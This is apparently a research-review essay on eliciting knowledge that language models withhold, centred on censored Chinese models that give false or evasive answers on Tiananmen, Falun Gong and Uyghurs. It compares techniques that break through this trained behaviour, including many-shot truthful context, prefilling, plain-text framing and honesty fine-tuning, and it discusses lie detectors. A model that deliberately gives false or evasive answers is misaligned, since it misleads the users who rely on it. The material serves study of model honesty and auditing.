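Planted secrets may be a poor substitute for withholding that arises in ordinary development. A behaviour added by brief fine-tuning can be confined to a small part of the network and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the technique being tested. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese developers' open models, whose training leads them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often give false or evasive answers on these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

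*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier research traced the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the model's weights and not just to its online interface. If the censorship came only from a separate filter in the online service, the answers would reveal little about the model itself.

Counting refusals would miss most of this censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. More often, the final answer left out or reworded material from the model's written reasoning. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models often deflect political requests made in Chinese, for example by pointing the user to official channels.

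### Setting an answer key

Nobody planted these facts, so Casademunt and colleagues had to establish what a truthful answer would contain. They did this in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics.
2. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, ten for tuning the techniques and 90 for the test.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics, answered each question 20 times, and another model broke its answers into single claims.
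4. The researchers kept claims that appeared at least three times and that Gemini 3 Flash judged to be correct, which left over 1,500 facts.

One question is why the Chinese authorities detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in late 2008. The answer key includes his role in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, which a model is unlikely to guess. But the key also contains much vaguer facts, such as that videos of an incident in a Hong Kong metro station spread widely on social media. A model could match some of these without knowing them, just by writing a more critical answer. Scoring names, dates and other specific details separately would show how much this affects the results.

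The researchers sampled ten replies per question for each technique. Gemini 3 Flash scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, based on its accuracy and completeness, and marked whether the reply mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

### Which techniques brought out the truth

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. "False" is the share of replies that contradicted at least one fact.

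| Technique | What the tester needs | 32B: honesty | 32B: false | 8B: honesty | 8B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be truthful | Text | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| 16 truthful answers on other topics | Text | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Starting the model's reply | Control of the reply's opening | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
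| Having the model write the user's next message | Control of the user's turn | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Plain text without chat formatting | Unformatted input | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Shifting activations towards truthfulness | Activations | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | Weights | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

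The larger model scored highest on honesty with a technique that works through any ordinary interface. The tester fills the conversation with 16 questions that the model has already answered truthfully, then asks the sensitive one. Random chat exchanges also helped considerably, so the honesty of the examples explains only part of the gain. The researchers think a long context may weaken the censorship training. Using more than 16 examples did not raise the score, which began to fall at 32.

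The smaller model gained most from fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Over ten replies to each question, it originally got 26% of the facts right more often than it contradicted them. Fine-tuning raised this to 73%. The training data did not cover the censored topics, so the model could not have learned the missing facts from it. This is the study's strongest evidence that the model already knew them, although some may have been easy to guess.

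Presenting the question as plain text, without the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, also worked well on both models. It lets the tester frame the answer as the work of an unbiased writer rather than the model's usual assistant. But chat interfaces do not allow unformatted input.

Techniques that extract artificially planted secrets may fail on real ones. Having the model write the user's next message worked best on planted secrets, revealing the hidden instruction and the user's gender over 96% of the time, but it was among the worst techniques on the two censored Qwen models and made both less honest. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words, which also explains its low rate of false replies. The larger one finished the user's message and then gave another censored answer.

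Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering did not raise its honesty score, which was 42.8 without reasoning and 42.1 with it. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, however, reasoning often brought out stored facts that models could not recall directly. The two tests used different models and questions, but their results suggest a rough way to tell whether a fact was withheld or hard to recall. It was probably hard to recall if it appears when the model reasons, and probably withheld if it appears only when the tester disrupts the model's usual role.

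### Asking a model to judge its own answers

A tester can also leave the answers as they are and try to find the false ones. Casademunt and colleagues asked each Qwen model to judge its own replies in two ways. They presented the reply as another model's, or they asked the model directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate or biased. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful replies that a judge catches and the share of truthful ones that it accepts. Random verdicts would score 50%.

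| Judge | Replies by the 32B model | Replies by the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, told that another model wrote the reply | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked about its last reply | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Activation classifier | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Attributing the reply to another model worked well and requires only text. The researchers describe its performance as close to the uncensored judge's. This is fair for the larger model, but the smaller one was 13 points behind the judge and wrongly flagged 29% of truthful replies. When asked about its own last reply, the smaller model did worse than chance, because it reported problems more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

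These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out replies on which their measures of truthfulness disagreed. A model acting as judge could also flag false replies by their tone, without comparing them with any stored fact, if those replies tend to sound like official statements. A tester could check this by including true statements in an official tone and false ones in a neutral tone.

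Detectors that read activations can have the same problem. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes one that flagged 88% of a model's lies, but also 95% of its honest denials and none of its honest answers that claimed knowledge. It had mostly learned to recognise denials. Detectors of this kind did no better than ones built from random directions in the activations when they were tested on a model with a secret about gender, whose lies and honest answers were both denials.

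Even a perfect judge would only show that a reply was false. The tester would still have to find the true answer, and the judge would miss any falsehood that the model believes.

### Larger models and remaining falsehoods

Two of the text techniques also worked on much larger censored models. The table shows the share of facts that each model got right more often than it contradicted over ten replies, with the share it contradicted more often in brackets.

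| Model | No technique | Plain text | 16 truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% (25%) | 87% (2%) | 92% (4%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% (31%) | 92% (2%) | 87% (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% (32%) | 81% (7%) | 67% (20%) |

Plain text worked much better than the truthful answers on Qwen3.5-397B, although Casademunt and colleagues say the two techniques performed very similarly. Plain text raised the model's honesty score for single replies from 27 to 76, while the truthful answers raised it only to 51. This matters to outside testers, who can use only the truthful answers through an ordinary chat interface.

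No technique removed every falsehood from any of the models. With plain text, 6% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and 14% of Qwen3.5's still contradicted at least one fact. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority does not solve this. If a model states a fact correctly in three replies, contradicts it in five and leaves it out of two, the benchmark counts the fact as contradicted, although the three correct replies suggest that the model may know it.

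Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with censorship, because a censored model can also lack a fact or fail to recall it. Even GPT-4.1-mini contradicted a fact in 4% of its replies. To estimate the share of ordinary errors, a tester could ask the same models equally obscure questions about the politics of countries their developers had no reason to censor.

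## What answers alone can and cannot establish

Most testers have only a model's answers, and what they can conclude from them rests on a short argument:

1. If a model gives a right answer that it could not have guessed and that the prompt did not supply, it holds the fact or can derive it from others.
2. If a model gives a wrong answer, that prompt failed to bring out the fact. Another prompt might succeed.
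3. No tester can try every prompt.
4. So right answers show that a model knows at least so much, but wrong answers never show that it knows no more. Answers set a lower bound on knowledge and no upper bound.

No one can try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Untried prompts can also work very differently from tried ones, because a small change to a template can raise accuracy by tens of percentage points. An upper bound on what a model knows therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the date its training text ends.

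Failures still count as evidence. How much they count depends on how often the tester's prompts miss facts that the model does hold. If $\pi$ is the probability, before testing, that the model holds the fact, $m$ is the chance that all the prompts miss a fact it holds, and lucky guesses are impossible, then

$$P(\text{held} \mid \text{all prompts fail}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1 - \pi)}.$$

Suppose the prior probability $\pi$ that a model holds a fact is 50%, and every prompt fails to elicit it. If the prompts all miss 10% of the facts the model holds ($m$ = 10%), the probability that it holds this one falls to 9%, but if $m$ is 90%, it falls only to 47%. A tester can estimate $m$ by trying the same kinds of prompt on facts the model certainly holds, such as invented ones taught by fine-tuning. That estimate would not apply to facts the model has been trained to withhold, because such training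 can make all the prompts fail together.

### Other sources of a right answer

A model can answer correctly without having learned the fact, by guessing, using information in the prompt, inferring the answer from other facts or choosing from a list of options. Each possibility needs its own control.

Philosophers disagree about why a lucky guess is not knowledge, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares several explanations. Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief, and Robert Nozick that it lacks justification. Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge has to result from aiming at the truth, while a guesser reaches it by accident. In practice, the control is the same as for templates, which is to remove or replace the subject and check whether the answer changes.

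The more prompts a tester tries, the more likely the model is to guess a fact correctly by chance. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. Over 100 prompts that each produce a new random guess, the chance of at least one right date is 24%. The tester should therefore treat a first success only as a lead, to be confirmed with new prompts. Random guessing would produce two more right dates in a row only once in about 133,000 attempts.

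The prompt can reveal the answer through a suggestive name, a solved example or an earlier turn in the conversation. To check for this, a tester can give the same prompt to a model of similar ability whose training ended before the event in question. If that model also answers correctly, the prompt probably contains enough to work out the answer. The tester also has to turn off any web search.

A model that has never read that platypuses have fur can infer it from knowing that platypuses are mammals and that mammals have fur. By the argument above, this counts as knowledge. To test whether a model has stored facts separately, a tester should choose facts that can't be inferred from others, such as birthdays, and forbid written reasoning. In the platypus example, the tester could describe an invented mammal and ask whether it has fur. If the model answers yes, it can make the inference, so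 its answer about platypuses doesn't prove that it stored that fact separately.

A model may also recognise an answer that it could not have produced. Open questions rule out success by recognition alone, but they also miss answers that the model can recognise yet never gives, even in 1,000 samples. To test recognition fairly, a tester can ask separate yes-or-no questions about the right answer and several equally plausible wrong ones. If the model says yes to all of them, its yes to the right answer is not evidence of recognition.

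### When the bound runs the other way

In this argument, a model knows a fact if it can produce it at least once under suitable conditions. One of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues formalise, based on Sartwell's, is much stricter. Under this definition, a model knows a true statement only if it is confident of the statement and of everything that follows from it, and is not confident of anything that implies the statement is false.

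Fierro and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, and those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the strict definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals.

Under this definition, a single contradiction shows that the model lacks knowledge, provided that it gives the conflicting answers with confidence. Right answers can't show that it has knowledge, however many it gives, because a fact has endlessly many consequences. Llama does meet a looser definition, based on J. L. Austin's, which covers only relevant consequences and allows exceptions.

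The researchers also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Zagzebski's definition had the broadest support, from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Answers alone cannot show that a model meets this definition, because the tester would also need to know what caused the answers. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes.

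### Two models with the same answers

Suppose a developer trains model A on text from which every mention of a certain chemist's birthplace has been removed. Model B learns the birthplace from the full text, but the developer then trains it to answer questions about the chemist exactly as A does. A tester tries 10,000 prompts on each model and gets identical answers, even though only B has stored the birthplace.

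Any method that uses only these answers must reach the same verdict on both models, because it has the same information about both. If the verdict is that the model lacks the fact, it is wrong about B. If the verdict is that the model withholds the fact, it is wrong about A. Better analysis of the same answers cannot solve this, so the tester needs further evidence:

- **New prompts:** Sixteen truthful answers on other topics, or a reply that the tester has begun, might bring the birthplace out of B. Success would settle the question, but failure would not.
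- **Indirect tasks:** B might include the town in a tour of places connected with the chemist, even if it denies knowing the birthplace.
- **Activations:** A classifier trained on other facts might rank the right town first in B but not in A.
- **Further training:** The tester could fine-tune both models to answer unrelated questions honestly. If only B then named the town, it must already have held the fact.
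- **Training records:** If a thorough search of A's training text finds neither the birthplace nor anything that implies it, A almost certainly lacks the fact. Records of B's later training could show that the developer rewarded its denials.

Someone who can see only a model's answers can use only the new prompts and the indirect tasks. Either method can show that B knows the fact, but neither can prove that A lacks it.

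### Knowledge that no prompt can bring out

Now suppose that A and B would give the same answers to every possible prompt, not just the 10,000 the tester tried. One could then argue that they know the same things. If no prompt can bring out the birthplace, B can never use it to answer a question or complete a task, so there seems little point in calling it knowledge.

Part of Holtzman and Tan's argument in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) supports this idea, though they do not go this far. They point out that a language model is a probability distribution, which gives no answers by itself. Only a model, a prompt and a decoding method together can be evaluated. If a better prompt produces a better result, they count that result as a capability of the combined system. On this view, if no prompt can bring out a fact, stating that fact would not be a capability of any such system.

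They also argue that experiments with prompts can reveal more than a list of abilities. In one of their examples, a model could use ciphers that shift each letter by one, three or 13 places, which are common online, but did much worse with other shifts. This suggests that the skill depended on what the model had read. The researchers did not need access to the model's internals to find this pattern.

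The main reply to the opposing view is that no tester ever tries every possible prompt. Even someone who accepts that view cannot conclude from 10,000 failed prompts that B lacks the fact, so the lower-bound argument still holds.

The difference between A and B can also have consequences that prompting cannot reveal. Anyone who can download B's weights might recover the birthplace with a little fine-tuning, but the same training would not recover it from A. This matters if the fact is dangerous and the developer is deciding whether to release the weights. If no method of reading or changing the weights could distinguish A from B either, the opposing view would be hard to reject, and any remaining dispute would be mostly about what "knowledge" means.

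Holtzman and Tan see prompting and the study of a model's internals as complementary, like behavioural psychology and neuroscience. Their definition of prompting includes reading probability distributions, which requires more than access to a model's answers.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

A tester can estimate how many more answers a model would give from the ones it has already given. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not seen. They asked models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference sites and counted how often each name appeared.

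Theorems that appear only once or twice suggest that others have narrowly missed appearing. If $n_s$ theorems have appeared exactly $s$ times, the classical estimate of how many new ones would appear if the tester doubled the number of queries is

$$n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - \dots$$

If 100 theorems appeared once, 40 twice, 15 three times and none more often, the estimate is 100 − 40 + 15 = 75. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version of the formula to estimate what 100 times as many further queries would produce, because the simple formula becomes unstable over that range.

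The estimates changed the ranking of some models. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o only 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. These totals cover only what more queries of the same kind would produce. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 201, far below the 1,331 for a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters, although Claude could almost certainly state many more than 201 theorems if asked about them by name. The method also counts names, so it includes theorems that the model cannot state.

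### Questioning a model until little new appears

In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an automated questioner to draw as many statements as possible about a topic from a model. They define the model's "extractable knowledge frontier" as all the distinct, valid statements that a fixed procedure would eventually obtain from it. This definition does not cover statements that only another procedure might find.

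They compared four ways of questioning Llama 3.1 405B about three areas of machine learning:

- repeatedly asking "What else?"
- having the model look for gaps in its earlier answers and fill them
- dividing the topic into subfields, dividing those again, and questioning the model about each
- asking the model to answer as several different experts

Software merged statements that expressed the same fact, and another model removed generic or irrelevant ones. Questioning stopped after 15 rounds, or earlier if a round added fewer than three new statements, increased the total by less than 1%, or was more than 90% repetition.

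The best method divided the topic into five subfields and each of those into five more. It produced about 20 times as many statements as asking "What else?" or searching for gaps. Both of those methods had levelled off, so a tester using only one of them could have concluded that the model could produce few further statements. This shows why answers set only a lower bound on a model's knowledge.

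The researchers pooled the statements from three sizes of Llama 3.1 and calculated each model's share of the pool. The shares averaged 27.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 36.9% for the 70-billion one and 39.0% for the largest. They add up to only 103%, so hardly any statement was credited to more than one model. Yet the largest model could probably have stated more than a small fraction of what the smallest one did. Either each model produced only a small part of what it could have said, or the software often failed to match statements that expressed the same fact in different words.

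The study also compared a general version of Qwen2.5 7B with one specialised in programming. On the topic of probabilistic methods, the general version produced 66.7% of the pooled statements and the specialised one 34.0%. Yang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that specialised training overwrote knowledge. But the specialised model may still store the facts it left out and be less likely to state them, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

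The "accuracy" score measures whether a statement is relevant, specific knowledge, without checking it against a reference source. In a small check, human reviewers confirmed 45 of 56 statements as correct and judged the other 11 obscure but plausible.

### Having models write an encyclopedia

A tester's choice of topics also limits what the answers can reveal. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) lets the models choose most of the topics. Starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, a model writes an encyclopedia article without searching for information and marks the names that deserve their own articles. Software removes generic terms and duplicates, and the remaining names become the next subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way, and a DeepSeek model and a Llama model each wrote about 120,000.

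For a sample of articles, GPT-4.1-nano extracted up to ten claims from each and checked them against Wikipedia or a list of 133 other websites. The search for evidence used only the article's subject, so the article's claims could not influence what it found. In a human check, the reviewer agreed with 88–94% of the "supported" and "insufficient evidence" verdicts. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, where a step is one link away from the starting article:

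| Articles | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from Vannevar Bush | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three steps | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six steps | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Subjects not on Wikipedia | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

If the verdicts are right, between 68% and 99% of the claims in the random sample are true, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are true. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, says that the model does not state more falsehoods as it moves further from the starting article. The evidence cannot establish this, because false claims about obscure subjects may be among those that no source covers. *LLMPEDIA* acknowledges elsewhere that the unverifiable claims could be either real knowledge or plausible inventions.

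Omissions are even harder to interpret. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, but this mostly reflects which links each model followed before the process stopped. The models also wrote each article only once, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that an omitted fact is not evidence that the model doesn't know it.

### Asking a model whether it knows

The most direct approach is to ask a model whether it can answer a question. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, compared such judgements with the models' actual answers. They calculated a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no",

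$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})},$$

and counted a score above 0.5 as a claim to know. A tester without token probabilities would see only the "yes" or "no".

Before any further training, Qwen2.5 7B answered 67.2% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly. It claimed to know 68.3% of the answers it got wrong, and denied knowing 12.2% of those it got right. Those rates imply the following numbers of questions:

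| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to know | 590 | 224 |
| Denies knowing | 82 | 104 |

The model could answer 44% of the questions it said it could not answer, so its denials are poor evidence that it lacks a fact.

Teaching a model new facts can make these judgements less reliable. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on factual questions, all of them answered more questions correctly, but in six the score separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Also training Qwen2.5 7B to judge its own knowledge raised its AUROC on new questions from 0.688 to 0.809. An existing method reached 0.810 on the original model without teaching it new facts.

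Even a perfect score of this kind would leave out stored facts that the model fails to recall. A judgement counts as right if it matches whether the model's greedy answer is correct, so a model that stores a fact but cannot recall it should say no. A model trained to withhold a fact could also say no.

In *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a separate, smaller network to estimate whether a model knows an answer. They use questions with known answers to train it to predict a score, which is the probability $p$ of the model's answer if that answer is right and $1 - p$ if it is wrong. A high score means that the model knows the answer, and a low score means that it does not. Scores in between cover uncertain answers, including right ones that might change if the tester asked again.

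A wrong answer with a probability of 95% scores 0.05 whether the model never learned the fact, learned a false version of it or is withholding the true one.
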